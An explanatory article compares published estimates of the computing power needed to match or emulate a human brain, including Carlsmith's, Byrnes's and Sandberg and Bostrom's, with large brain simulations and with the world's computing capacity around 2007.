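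A program must also work out when each neuron fires. There are thousands of times fewer neurons than synapses, but the program may have to check each neuron hundreds or thousands of times a second, which can make up the difference. A very simple rule applied every hundredth of a second takes 100 FLOP/s per neuron. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, a standard set of equations for a neuron's electrical currents, takes about a million. For 10^11 neurons, the totals are 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP/s, the same range as for the synapses. More detailed cell models need far more computation, but Carlsmith thinks even Hodgkin–Huxley is more than is needed to match the brain's abilities.

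Learning might add as much again. Carlsmith allows up to 100 FLOP per spike for it, though he suspects the true number is lower. Training an artificial neural network in the usual way takes only about twice as much arithmetic as running it, and some changes in the brain, such as the growth of new synapses, are rare compared with spikes. He expects the brain's other kinds of signal to add little. Many of the chemicals that neurons release spread slowly and affect whole groups of cells at once. Glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, are about as numerous as neurons, but by one estimate each uses only 3% as much energy as a neuron.

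He admits that the low and high ends of these ranges are "neither principled nor fully independent". He started from one FLOP per spike and then added a margin of a hundred, which is partly why the ranges for synapses, firing and learning all look alike.

### Could the range be wrong?

The count could be too low because it includes only the moments when a spike arrives. If a program had to update every synapse every millisecond, as some brain simulations do, it would need 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s at one FLOP per update. Simulating some neurons may also require finer timing than the simple models provide. Cells in an owl's hearing system, for instance, respond to timing differences of less than 10 microseconds.

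The mechanistic estimate could also be too high, which Carlsmith illustrates by applying the same method to the V100 graphics chip. The chip has about 2 × 10^10 transistors and a clock that ticks about 10^9 times a second. Somebody who didn't know how it worked might allow one FLOP per transistor per tick and conclude that matching it would take 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. The chip actually performs about 10^14 FLOP/s, so the estimate would be 200,000 times too high. Counting synapses and spikes might overestimate the brain's computation in the same way. Recordings from networks of thousands of neurons suggest that their activity often varies in only about ten independent ways, which a program might be able to track directly.

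Carlsmith finds the arguments for lower numbers stronger than those for higher ones. Neuroscientists disagree with each other, and he noticed that their answers often depended on whether they assumed, until someone proved otherwise, that a simple model is adequate or that the biological detail matters. No experiment has settled this, partly because nobody knows what most of the brain's circuits do, so nobody can test whether a simplified circuit still does its job. Even the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has just 302 neurons, has no simulation that behaves like the real animal in a wide range of situations.

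### Three other methods

Carlsmith's functional method, a more general version of Moravec's argument, assumes that the rest of the brain needs computation in proportion to the part whose work a program can already do. Besides the retina, he considers the visual cortex, which processes images, and compares it with image-recognition networks. He treats the result as weak evidence that 10^17 FLOP/s isn't far too low. He doesn't trust it further because nobody knows exactly what the visual cortex does, or how much of its work an image-recognition network covers.

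Eric Drexler, a researcher best known for his work on nanotechnology, made a broader comparison in 2019, using the computation needed by Google systems for image recognition and translation and by a speech-recognition system called Deep Speech 2. He concluded that a machine with 10^15 FLOP/s probably equals or exceeds the brain in raw capacity. His argument is more persuasive than one from the retina alone because it covers several abilities, but he too had to judge what fraction of a brain does the same work as each program.

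The limit method uses physics to set a maximum. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information must release at least a certain small amount of heat. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can only erase so many bits each second. Sandberg calculated in 2016 that it can perform at most 1.6 × 10^22 irreversible operations per second. (He took the minimum energy to be 1.3 × 10^-21 joules. The standard formula gives about 3 × 10^-21 at body temperature, which lowers the maximum to about 7 × 10^21.)

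This gives a maximum for FLOP/s only if a computer wouldn't need many more operations than the brain does to perform the same tasks. Carlsmith doesn't consider the argument conclusive, though several experts he spoke to were confident of something like it. The true figure is probably far below the maximum. One study he cites found that neurons and synapses use 10^5 to 10^8 times the theoretical minimum energy for handling information, although cells can come close to the minimum when they assemble proteins.

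The communication method starts from how fast signals travel around the brain. AI Impacts measured this in traversed edges per second (TEPS), the number of connections in a network that a machine can follow each second. It estimated between 1.8 × 10^13 and 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS for the brain. A small sample of computers had about 1.7 billion TEPS for every 10^12 FLOP/s. If the brain had the same ratio of TEPS to FLOP/s, it would perform the equivalent of roughly 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

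But there is little reason to expect the same balance. Computers are good at arithmetic and comparatively poor at moving data, while the brain stores and processes information in the same place. If the brain devotes more of its capacity to communication than a computer does, this method overstates the FLOP/s needed to match the brain. Carlsmith says he hasn't vetted the method and mentions it mainly to encourage further work.

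Overall, Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain, given the right program. He puts the chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed at under 10%. These are the personal judgements of a philosopher by training, and he warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards lower figures. His estimates also leave a lot of room for the true requirement to fall between 10^15 and 10^21 FLOP/s.

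### A lower estimate, and sparse operations

Byrnes accepts Carlsmith's mechanistic method but argues in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* that 10^14 FLOP/s is a very conservative upper bound. He thinks the evidence favours 10^14 synapses over 10^15, because the higher count assumes every neuron has as many synapses as the large cells of the cortex. He also prefers a firing rate of 0.1 spikes per second rather than 1. He assumes 10^13 to 10^14 spikes at synapses each second and counts one FLOP for each.

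He would then cut the total by a large factor, perhaps 100, to between 10^11 and 10^12 FLOP/s, because imitating neurons takes more computation than doing their work directly. He says he offers no justification for the factor of 100, so it is better to treat 10^14 as his estimate and the reduction as a hunch. In 2023 he gave a 75% chance that a gaming PC with an RTX 4090 graphics card, rated at 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s, could run a human-level AI at human speed, assuming people had already spent a few years making the program efficient.

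Other forecasters gave far higher estimates. When Byrnes wrote, the median answer from 108 people on the forecasting site Metaculus was 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. They were answering a somewhat different question, about how much computation such systems would actually use five years after the first was demonstrated. Byrnes reaffirmed his own view in June 2024 after correcting parts of his argument about memory, and he left the figure of 10^14 unchanged when he added to the post in December 2025.

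This figure is hard to compare with a graphics card's rating because the two measure different kinds of operation. Nearly all of the brain's synapses are idle in any given millisecond, and the count of 10^14 leaves the idle ones out. A graphics card reaches its rated speed only on dense arithmetic, in which it multiplies large blocks of numbers whether or not most of them are zero. A card that had to step through 10^15 possible connections a hundred times a second, nearly all of them idle or absent, would need 10^17 FLOP/s to do the same useful work. It would also spend much of its time waiting for data from memory.

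Carlsmith regards this as an engineering challenge, since chip designers are already trying to build hardware that skips the zeroes. In the computers of 2007, the problem mainly affects the graphics chips, which account for most of the larger total of 2 × 10^20. An ordinary processor can more easily skip a synapse that has received no spike, though it still has to fetch the data for each synapse that has received one.

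Byrnes answers that a good program wouldn't copy the brain's wiring. He supports this with a rough comparison to GPT-3, a language model from 2020. One pass forwards and backwards through GPT-3 takes about 3 × 10^11 FLOP. If the brain runs at 10^14 FLOP/s, and a tenth of the cortex spends 0.3 seconds on a comparable thought, the brain uses about 3 × 10^12 FLOP. On those assumptions, a dense program needs a tenth as many operations as the brain. But the comparison holds only if one pass through GPT-3 achieves as much as one human thought, which is much of what the two sides disagree about.

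The objection is serious for a program that imitates neurons one by one, but much weaker for one that does the same job in a way that suits the chip. Nobody had the second kind in 2007. For hardware of that period, 10^14 seems a reasonable optimistic estimate, 10^15 a reasonable central one, and 10^17 a cautious one that also allows for much of the inefficiency of sparse operations.

### The estimates side by side

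The table treats instructions, calculations and FLOP as equal.

| Author | Method | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Merkle, 1989 | Scaling up from the retina | 10^12 to 10^14 |
| Moravec, 1998 | Scaling up from the retina by volume | 10^14 |
| Moravec's figures, rescaled | Scaling up from the retina by number of neurons | 10^12 |
| Bostrom, 1998 | Synapses × 100 signals per second × 5 bits | 10^17 |
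| Kurzweil, 1999 | Connections × 200 calculations per second | 2 × 10^16 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 and 2012 | Scaling up from programs and a theory of the cortex | 10^14 to 10^15 |
| Hall, 2007 | Neurons × connections × firing rate, reduced tenfold | 10^16 |
| AI Impacts | Communication speed | 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 |
| Sandberg, 2016 | Physical limit on erasing information | at most 1.6 × 10^22 |
| Drexler, 2019 | Comparison with several AI systems | 10^15 is enough |
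| Carlsmith, 2020 | Mechanistic method | 10^13 to 10^17 |
| Carlsmith, 2020 | Overall judgement | 10^15 is more likely than not enough |
| Byrnes, 2023 | Mechanistic method with lower inputs | at most 10^14 |

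## How much computation does simulating the brain's cells take?

Simulating the brain's cells takes from about 10^15 to more than 10^40 operations per second, depending on how much of each cell the program copies. The bottom of that range overlaps with Carlsmith's estimate of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s for matching what a brain can do. A whole brain emulation may need far more than Carlsmith's estimate, because it has to reproduce one person's memories and habits, and nobody knows which details of the cells it could leave out.

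### Multiplying up the cost

The simplest estimate multiplies four numbers:

neurons × synapses per neuron × updates per second × operations per update = operations per second

Take a brain of 68 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each. If a program updates every connection 1,000 times a second, and each update takes one operation, the total is:

6.8 × 10^10 × 10^3 × 10^3 × 1 = 6.8 × 10^16 operations per second

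A thousand updates a second is reasonable because the fastest signals take about a millisecond to cross a synapse, as Nautilus' *Why is the human brain so efficient* explains. The neuron count is also roughly right. AI Impacts' *Scale of the Human Brain* cites a physical count of between 60 and 100 billion. The number of connections is much less certain, but AI Impacts' best guess for the total works out to roughly 1,500 for each of 68 billion neurons.

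The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the simple case | Operations per second |
|---|---|
| None | 6.8 × 10^16 |
| 86 billion neurons | 8.6 × 10^16 |
| 10,000 connections per neuron | 6.8 × 10^17 |
| 10,000 updates per second | 6.8 × 10^17 |
| 10 operations per update | 6.8 × 10^17 |
| Updating a synapse only when a spike arrives, once a second on average | 6.8 × 10^13 |

The three tenfold increases together would raise the total to 6.8 × 10^19. Skipping idle synapses makes the largest difference, but the actual reduction would be slightly smaller than the last row shows, because the program still has to keep track of the neurons between spikes.

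Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap of what copying a human brain would require, discuss programs that update neurons at regular steps and synapses only when a spike arrives. The cost of one second of brain activity is then the sum of two parts:

neurons × steps per second × cost of updating a neuron

neurons × firing rate × synapses per neuron × cost of delivering a spike

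With 1,000 steps a second and an average of one spike per neuron per second, the simple case requires 6.8 × 10^13 neuron updates and the same number of spike deliveries each second. If an update takes 13 FLOP and a delivery takes one, the total is about 10^15 FLOP/s, a seventieth of the computation needed to update every synapse at every step.

The figure of 13 FLOP comes from a comparison of neuron models by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, which Sandberg and Bostrom reproduce. The model that needs the least computation, integrate-and-fire, adds up a neuron's inputs and produces a spike when they pass a threshold. It takes 5 FLOP for each millisecond of activity and reproduces 3 of the features of real neurons that Izhikevich looked for. His own model takes 13 FLOP and reproduces 21. The Hodgkin–Huxley model takes 1,200 FLOP and reproduces 19, but it represents the electrical currents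 that cause spikes, while Izhikevich's model imitates only the resulting pattern of spikes.

All these estimates treat a neuron as a single point with one voltage. A real neuron has long branches, and the voltage varies along them. Modellers therefore divide the cell into compartments, each short enough for its voltage to be nearly uniform, and solve the equations for every compartment. Sandberg and Bostrom allow about 10,000 compartments per neuron, roughly one for each synapse. If each compartment takes as much arithmetic as a Hodgkin–Huxley neuron, simulating the brain in the simple case takes about 8 × 10^20 FLOP/s, 12,000 times the starting figure.

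A neuron may not need so many compartments. Sandberg and Bostrom cite a 2006 review in which Herz, Gollisch and colleagues report that models with only a few compartments can perform most of the computations known to matter to an animal. The possible exceptions involve complicated processing in the dendrites. With six compartments per neuron, the requirement falls to about 5 × 10^17 FLOP/s, not counting the synapses.

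Shorter time steps require still more computation. The ion channels in a neuron's membrane, which let charged particles in and out, open in about a tenth of a millisecond. A model that tracks individual channels and enzymes needs steps 10 to 1,000 times shorter than that. It also has many more variables to track, because each compartment contains hundreds of kinds of chemicals and thousands of kinds of proteins.

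### How much detail would be enough?

Sandberg and Bostrom set out eleven levels of detail for simulating a brain, adapted from a scheme by the neuroscientist John Fiala. They give no processing estimate for level 1 (ordinary AI), level 2 (which treats each brain region as a unit) or level 11 (a quantum simulation). For each of the other eight levels, they estimate the processing speed and memory needed to run a human brain in real time, and the earliest year in which $1 million would buy hardware with both.

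| Level | What the model follows | FLOP/s | Terabytes of memory | Year for memory | Year for speed, ordinary computers | Year for speed, supercomputers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 | 50 | by 2008 | 2023 | 2008 |
| 4 | Each neuron's spikes and the state of each synapse | 10^18 | 8,000 | 2019 | 2042 | 2019 |
| 5 | Currents and voltages within each neuron | 10^22 | 10,000 | 2019 | 2068 | 2033 |
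| 6 | Also the concentrations of small molecules | 10^25 | 10^6 | 2029 | 2087 | 2044 |
| 7 | Also proteins and the activity of genes | 10^26 | 10^7 | 2034 | 2093 | 2048 |
| 8 | Also the states of protein complexes | 10^27 | 10^8 | 2038 | 2100 | 2052 |
| 9 | Also where in the cell the complexes are | 10^30 | 10^9 | 2043 | 2119 | 2063 |
| 10 | Individual molecules | 10^43 | 3 × 10^14 | 2069 | 2201 | 2111 |

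A simulated body and a convincing environment for it would add less than 10^15 FLOP/s, which matters only at level 3.

The roadmap grew out of a workshop that the Future of Humanity Institute held in Oxford in May 2007, with experts in neuroscience, brain scanning and computing. In an informal poll there, participants roughly agreed that an emulation would need level 4, 5 or 6. Two participants were more hopeful about simpler models. Two others thought the first emulations might need some elements of level 8 or 9, although later ones could mostly run at level 4 or 5. Fiala thought level 4 was the minimum for capturing what is specific to one person's brain, but level 6 or deeper was probably necessary to capture everything its cells compute.

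The consensus therefore spans a factor of ten million, from 10^18 to 10^25 FLOP/s. It also came from a poll of a small group with an interest in the subject, so it is little more than evidence of what informed people guessed in 2007.

The right level depends on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation. Someone copying a computer can track its bits and ignore the exact currents in its transistors, because small differences in current don't change the bits. In a turbulent fluid, however, tiny movements affect large ones, so an accurate prediction has to include the tiny ones. If small chemical details in the brain average out at the synapse, level 4 could be enough. If they don't average out at any level, emulation is impossible however fast the computer is.

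The roadmap's evidence on how much detail a simulation needs is mixed. About 200 kinds of chemical take part in changing the strength of synapses, which suggests that a simple model of learning would miss a lot. But many of them may do the same few basic jobs, in which case a handful of numbers per synapse could replace them. Stimulating a single neuron can influence an animal's decision about what it senses, so small disturbances sometimes matter. This supports modelling individual neurons, but it doesn't show that the molecules inside them matter too.

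Some people have argued that the brain computes with its molecules. The roadmap lists an estimate of 10^23 FLOP/s based on Paul Thagard's suggestion in 2002 that individual proteins may count as computing elements. Another, of 10^28, comes from Jack Tuszynski, who in 2006 treated the parts of microtubules, tiny tubes that help give cells their shape, as bits that switch every few nanoseconds. Both estimates assume the disputed claim that each molecule does useful computation, so they can't be used as evidence for it.

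### Checking the roadmap's figures and dates

Two of the roadmap's speed figures don't follow from their inputs. At level 4 it assumes 10^15 connections, 10 FLOP per update and 1,000 updates per second, which multiply to 10^19 FLOP/s, not the 10^18 it gives. At level 5 it takes the computation needed for one millisecond of activity and multiplies it by 10,000 steps per second. It should multiply by 1,000, the number of milliseconds in a second, which gives 10^21 FLOP/s.

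An appendix to the roadmap repeats the level 5 calculation for 10^11 neurons with 10^4 compartments each and gets only 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP per second. It treats the 1,200 FLOP needed for a millisecond as if they covered a whole second, so the result is a thousand times too low. The correct figure is 1.2 × 10^21. People who quote the roadmap on the computation needed for an electrically realistic brain are therefore using a figure that is about a thousand times too low if they quote 10^18, or about ten times too high if they quote 10^22.

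Sandberg and Bostrom call all these estimates debatable. They didn't think exact numbers were necessary, because they expected computers to improve so fast that needing ten times as much computing power would delay an emulation by only about five years.

The roadmap's dates assume that past trends continue, with the speed $1 buys growing tenfold every 6.4 years for ordinary computers and every 3.7 years for supercomputers. The supercomputer dates look too early for a budget of $1 million. They start from Roadrunner, which reached about 10^15 FLOP/s in 2008 but cost about $100 million, so $1 million would have bought about a hundredth of that speed. On the roadmap's own trend, a $1 million machine would reach level 4 in about 2026 instead of 2019. The printed dates fit a project that can afford a machine as expensive as Roadrunner.

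A shortage of memory is harder to get around than a shortage of speed, which only makes a simulation run slower. If the machine can't hold the state of every synapse in memory, it has to fetch data from disks or recalculate it each time, and either can slow the simulation enormously.

### Does processing in dendrites raise the requirement?

The usual estimates treat dendrites as cables that carry signals to the neuron's cell body. In a 2015 blog post comparing the brain with deep learning, the AI researcher Tim Dettmers argued that this view is badly out of date. Dendrites can also produce spikes. When the voltage in a branch rises far enough, a surge spreads along it and strengthens the signals in neighbouring branches. This may make the neuron fire, or only make it more likely to fire a moment later.

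Dettmers compared each neuron to a small convolutional network, a type of AI system used to recognise images. These networks slide small grids of numbers, called filters, over an image to detect patterns. He based the filter sizes on cells in the cerebellum, which contains most of the brain's neurons, including about 50 billion granule cells. He gave each granule cell four dendrites with three branches each and let it combine signals from five time steps, which made a filter of 3 × 4 × 5 numbers. For the much larger Purkinje cells, which have around 1,000 dendrites and 100,000 synapses each, he used filters of 10 × 1,000 × 5.

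Dettmers put the brain's total at 1.075 × 10^21 FLOP/s. He estimated that the fastest supercomputer of July 2013 managed about 5.8 × 10^14 FLOP/s on practical work, which made the brain nearly two million times faster. He called his figure for the brain a lower bound because it leaves out learning, the shapes of the dendrites, changes in proteins and genes, and the glia. He concluded that computers were unlikely to reach such speeds this century.

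Critics replied that the calculation includes a lot of unnecessary arithmetic. Dividing his total by 86 billion neurons and 200 time steps a second gives 62.5 million operations per neuron per step. The figure is this high because the calculation pairs every synapse on a neuron with every branch, including branches that the synapse isn't on. A program could instead add up the signals on each branch and pass only the result towards the cell body. The number of operations would then depend on the number of synapses plus the number of branches, rather than their product.

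The treatment of time adds another factor of 25, because the calculation combines five recent steps for the synapses with five for the branches. A program that keeps a running record of each neuron's state needs to update it only once per step and can skip the idle synapses. Together these changes would lower the total by a factor of tens of thousands, to between 10^16 and 10^17 FLOP/s.

Dettmers knew that brain simulations save computation by approximating the spread of electrical charge with simple equations, and he accepted that this reproduces realistic activity. He counted convolutions because he thought a program needs them to learn anything meaningful. So his figure is for one way of building a brain-like program, and he didn't show that every way takes as much computation.

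He argued that brains use so much energy that evolution should have removed any large amount of wasted processing, and he thought it arrogant to expect programmers to do better while they still don't understand how the brain learns. But evolution favored brains that save energy and space, and a process that takes little of either in a cell may take many operations on a computer.

His figure is close to the corrected estimate for level 5, which also models the electrical activity in every branch. It is therefore a plausible estimate of the computation needed to simulate dendrites in detail, but poor evidence for a minimum requirement.

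### Simulations on the machines of the 2000s

Researchers ran several very large brain models during the 2000s, so the theory can be compared with what real machines did. Multiplying a machine's peak speed by the time it took to simulate one second gives the most arithmetic it could have done for that second. Dividing that by the number of synapses in the model, then multiplying by 10^15, the approximate number in a human brain, gives a rough estimate of the computing speed needed to simulate a human brain in real time.

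Izhikevich ran the first model with as many neurons as a human brain. He finished on 27 October 2005, according to his website, as quoted in Kulchenko's *Simulation of Large-Scale Brain Models*. The model had 10^11 neurons and almost 10^15 synapses, and it produced some of the rhythms found in real brains. Simulating one second of activity took 50 days on a cluster of 27 three-gigahertz processors, which is more than four million times slower than a brain.

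The 27 processors went through about 3.5 × 10^17 clock cycles in that time. If a processor does about one operation per cycle, a machine would have to do 3.5 × 10^17 operations per second to run the model in real time. That is about five times the result of the simple formula and a third of the roadmap's figure for level 4.

Such a small cluster could not have stored 10^15 synapses, which would take 8,000 terabytes at the roadmap's 8 bytes each. Instead of storing them, Izhikevich's program generated the connections at random and recomputed them whenever it needed them. Acamedia's *Large brain simulations* adds that this version had no plasticity, so its synapses couldn't change with experience. A model that doesn't store its synapses can't keep what it learns in them, so Sandberg and Bostrom considered the method unsuitable for emulation.

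IBM's researchers did store their synapses. Their program, C2, updated neurons every millisecond and synapses only when spikes arrived. The neurons were single points that imitated the behaviour of real ones, and the synapses could learn from the timing of spikes. An early run had 8 million neurons with 6,300 synapses each, on a BlueGene/L with 4,096 processors and one terabyte of memory. Sandberg and Bostrom say it ran ten times slower than real time.

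Dharmendra Modha (2007), the group's leader, reported that by November 2007 it had simulated a rat-scale cortex with 55 million neurons and 442 billion synapses, about 3.5 times the size of its earlier mouse-scale model. The run used 32,768 BlueGene/L processors and 8 terabytes of memory. In 2008 Modha described the simulation as running "in near real-time".

Whether that is fair depends on how often the neurons fired. The time needed to simulate one second was proportional to the neurons' average firing rate, at 9 seconds for each spike per second. At 0.16 spikes per second, Lennie's estimate for the human cortex, a simulated second would have taken about 1.5 seconds. At 5 spikes per second, it would have taken 45 seconds.

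These processors could do at most about 9 × 10^13 FLOP/s, going by the speeds Sandberg and Bostrom list for BlueGene/L. At one spike per second, that allows about 1,800 FLOP per synapse for each simulated second. A brain with 10^15 synapses would need 1.8 × 10^18 FLOP/s, and one with 10^14 would need a tenth of that. The roadmap's 10^18 for level 4 therefore agrees quite well with estimates based on a program that people had run.

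Memory was further from human scale than speed was. C2 used about 18 bytes per synapse, so simulating a human brain would have taken between 1,800 and 18,000 terabytes. The computer used for this run had 8 terabytes.

More detailed neuron models take much more computation. In 2006 Mikael Djurfeldt and colleagues simulated 22 million neurons, each with six Hodgkin–Huxley compartments, and 11 billion synapses. Each simulated second took 5,942 seconds on a Blue Gene machine with a nominal speed of 1.15 × 10^13 FLOP/s. At the same computation per synapse, simulating a brain with 10^15 synapses in real time would take about 6 × 10^21 FLOP/s.

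This run also shows that a simple formula can greatly underestimate the computing capacity a simulation needs. Multiplying the number of neurons by six compartments and 1,200 FLOP per millisecond gives about 1.6 × 10^14 FLOP for a second of activity. At its nominal speed, the machine could have done more than 400 times that amount in the time the run took. The gap is partly because most of the work went into the synapses, each with three changing quantities to track, and partly because real programs rarely reach a machine's nominal speed.

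### The cat-scale run and Markram's objection

Ananthanarayanan, Esser and colleagues (2009) used IBM's C2 simulator to run a model larger than a cat's cortex, with 1.6 billion neurons and 8.87 trillion synapses. They ran it on Dawn, a Blue Gene/P supercomputer with 147,456 processors and 144 terabytes of memory. The model filled essentially all of that memory and ran hundreds of times slower than real time.

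Reports of the run made it sound more complete than it was. Scientific American's *IBM Simulates 4.5 percent of the Human Brain* (2011) also said in its headline that IBM had simulated all of a cat's brain, although the model covered only the cortex and the region that relays signals to it. The 4.5% figure is right if a human brain has about 2 × 10^14 synapses, but if it has 10^15, the model had less than 1% as many.

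Henry Markram, the neuroscientist who led the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland, publicly objected that comparing the model to a cat's brain was misleading. The simulated neurons were points, with no branches or realistic ion channels, and he considered the synapses trivially simple. He thought that having the right number of such units didn't make the model anything like a cat's brain.

Markram's own project, Blue Brain, shows how much computation this simplification saves. It aimed to reproduce about 10,000 neurons with their real branching shapes on a Blue Gene with about 8,000 processors. He said in Computerwoche's *Blue brain power* that each processor would handle one to ten of these complex neurons. The same machine could have run as many as 100 million simple ones. A complex neuron therefore needed roughly 1,000 to 12,000 times as much computation as a simple one, about what the formula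 gives for a neuron with thousands of compartments.

He was right about what the IBM model left out, and those omissions mean it wasn't an emulation, but they don't prove that the missing detail matters for intelligence. Nobody could test that with either model, because neither had a task to perform. Dettmers makes the related criticism that researchers running any such simulation check whether its activity looks like a brain's without knowing what the activity means or whether the model has stored any memories.

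The IBM model used averages of measured patterns of connection between layers of the cortex. Like the other large models of the time, it didn't copy the wiring of an individual animal. Sandberg and Bostrom use the word "emulation" only for a model that includes all the relevant properties of the original, and by that standard all of these runs were simulations.

### Larger machines since 2009

IBM went on to simulate 530 billion neurons in November 2012, about six times as many as a human brain has. Popular Science's *Million neuron artificial brain works real time* (2013) reports that the simulation ran 1,500 times slower than real time on a supercomputer that used 8 megawatts. The number of neurons was no longer a useful measure of how close anyone had come to simulating a brain.

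In 2013 a Japanese and German team used Japan's K computer to simulate 1.73 billion neurons and 10.4 trillion synapses. Medical Design Briefs' *Supercomputer used to create giant neuronal network simulation* says the run used 82,944 processors and took 40 minutes to simulate one second of activity, 2,400 times slower than real time. Each synapse used 24 bytes of memory, according to Gizmodo's *This computer took 40 minutes to simulate one second*, so the synapses alone filled about 250 terabytes. The program, NEST, treated neurons as points. The team wanted to test the limits of the software and the computer, not to reproduce any particular brain.

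The K computer could do about 10^16 FLOP/s, so the run looks surprisingly slow. Per synapse, it used about 1,300 times as much computing capacity as IBM's rat-scale run would have at one spike per second. Both used simple neurons, so biological detail can't explain a gap that size. Large simulations spend much of their time moving spikes between processors and finding the right synapses in memory, which a rating in FLOP/s doesn't measure.

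Memory can also limit the number of neurons in a simulation. In the software of that period, every processor stored at least one bit for every neuron in the network, so that it could check whether an incoming spike affected the neurons it was simulating. For a billion neurons, that takes at least 125 megabytes on each processor. Markus Diesmann, who led the K computer project, told R&D World that a network the size of the human brain would need 100 times as much memory per processor as supercomputers then had. Adding more processors doesn't help, because each new one needs its own copy of this information.

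After the 2013 run, Diesmann predicted that exascale computers, which do 10^18 FLOP/s, would be able to simulate the whole brain down to its individual cells and synapses. Tech Savvy Patient (2013) quotes him as reasoning that a machine of about 10^16 FLOP/s had already represented 1% of the brain's network. He was predicting that an exascale computer could hold the model, not that it could run it in real time. A machine 100 times as fast, running a network 100 times as large, would still take about 40 minutes to simulate one second, so it would need to run more than 2,000 times faster to reach real time.

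The newest large models use more of their computing to simulate each cell in detail. In 2025 researchers from Japan and the Allen Institute in the United States used the Fugaku supercomputer to simulate a mouse's whole cortex, with nearly 10 million biologically detailed neurons and 26 billion synapses. IBM's rat-scale model had about 17 times as many synapses in 2007. Fugaku is more than 4,000 times as fast as the part of BlueGene/L that IBM used, but the mouse cortex simulation still ran slower than real time.

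The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) says the main barrier to brain emulation is now a lack of experimental data rather than hardware, since nobody has recorded the activity of any animal's whole brain at the level of single neurons. It suggests that faithful models of animals with fewer than a million neurons, such as fruit flies and bees, could be possible within a decade for a few hundred million dollars. A human brain has about a million times as many neurons as a fruit fly's, and the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts a human emulation a few decades away.

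In 2007, nobody had mapped the wiring of a whole mouse brain, let alone a human one, so even a computer fast enough to emulate a human brain would have lacked the data to do it. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust report on mapping all 70 million neurons of a mouse. Imaging would cost $200 million to $300 million and take 20 electron microscopes about five years. Paying people to correct the computer's tracing of the connections would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion.

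## How many brains' worth of hardware existed, and could it have run one mind?

If 10^14 to 10^17 operations per second are enough to match a brain, the world's general-purpose computers in 2007 together had the speed of 64 to 64,000 brains. But most of them sat in separate homes and offices, and no program could have used them as one machine. The fastest single computer had the speed of about six brains on the lowest estimate and less than a hundredth of a brain on the highest.

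### Dividing the hardware by the brain

The table counts one instruction as one FLOP. The columns for 10^14, 10^15 and 10^17 are optimistic, central and cautious estimates for a program that matches what a brain can do. The other two columns are Sandberg and Bostrom's figures for emulating a brain, 10^18 for tracking every neuron's spikes and 10^22 for also tracking the currents inside each neuron.

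| Hardware and operations per second | 10^14 | 10^15 | 10^17 | 10^18 | 10^22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home computer, 10^10 | 1/10,000 | 1/100,000 | 1/10 million | 1/100 million | 1/10^12 |
| BlueGene/L at its largest, 5.6 × 10^14 | 5.6 | 0.56 | 1/180 | 1/1,800 | 1/18 million |
| A machine like Roadrunner, 10^15 | 10 | 1 | 1/100 | 1/1,000 | 1/10 million |
| All general-purpose computers, 6.4 × 10^18 | 64,000 | 6,400 | 64 | 6.4 | 1/1,600 |
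| The total with application-specific chips, 2 × 10^20 | 2 million | 200,000 | 2,000 | 200 | 1/50 |

A home computer falls short by a factor of at least 10,000 in every column, and nothing in the world was fast enough for the 10^22 emulation. The general-purpose total meets every other requirement, but only narrowly at 10^18. Correcting the roadmap's arithmetic raises that requirement to 10^19, which leaves the total just short of one brain.

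Whether either of the two supercomputers could have run one mind depends on which of the three estimates for matching a brain is right. Both machines easily exceed the lowest estimate, 10^14, but fall short of the highest, 10^17, by a factor of 100 or more. At the central estimate, 10^15, the result is so close that errors the division ignores could change the answer either way, such as the gap between a machine's rated speed and the speed real programs reach.

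AI Impacts' *Global computing capacity* does the same division for 2015. Using 10^18 FLOP/s per brain, the median of the estimates its researchers knew of, it gets the equivalent of 200 to 1,500 extra minds. With the smallest brain estimate and the largest hardware estimate, it gets 50 million. Grace (2016), in *What if you turned the world's hardware into AI minds*, compares the median result to the extra staff a company could hire for a few hundred million dollars a year. The median is unreliable, though, because the brain estimates range from 3 × 10^13 to 10^25 FLOP/s and mix estimates for doing the brain's job with estimates for copying its cells. The median therefore depends on how many of each kind people happened to publish.

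The brain simulations of the time couldn't show which column was right. Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations* criticizes Markram's project for lacking "a well-defined criterion for judging success", and adds that anyone can simulate a huge number of equations and claim the result is like a brain.

Having the speed of a brain also doesn't make a computer intelligent. Hilbert calculates on his website that the general-purpose computers of 2007 were together more than 25,000 times as powerful as Watson, the IBM computer that competed on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. By that estimate, Watson performed up to 2.6 × 10^14 instructions per second, about two and a half times as many as a brain if a brain performs 10^14, but it only answered quiz questions.

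### The claim that all the world's computers equalled one brain

Hilbert and López's paper, published in February 2011, compares the speed of the world's general-purpose computers with that of a human brain, and the amount of stored data with the information in a person's DNA. When it came out, USC Today reported that the computers and the nerve impulses of a single brain were in "the same general order of magnitude". The headline of Popular Science's *All the Digital Data In the World* equated the data itself with one human brain, a comparison the paper does not make.

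A note to the *Science* paper, included in the text that Leitl copied, multiplies 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and a maximum of 1,000 impulses per second, which gives 10^17 impulses per second. Dividing 6.4 × 10^18 by 10^17 gives 64. Hilbert uses this number on his website, where he writes that the computers of 2007 matched the maximum nerve impulses of 64 people, and that those of 1999 matched one person's. The "one brain" version was therefore off by a factor of 64 on the researchers' own figures, though the paper had said only that the two numbers were in the same ballpark.

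Even the figure of 64 brains is too low for normal brain activity, because a brain doesn't have the energy for anything near 1,000 spikes per neuron per second. At one spike per second, the same connections carry 10^14 impulses per second, and the world's computers equal 64,000 brains. *A real-time simulation of the human brain* (Furber, 2004) assumes ten times as many connections and a firing rate of a few tens per second. That gives about 10^16 impulses per second, which would make the world's computers equal to 640 brains.

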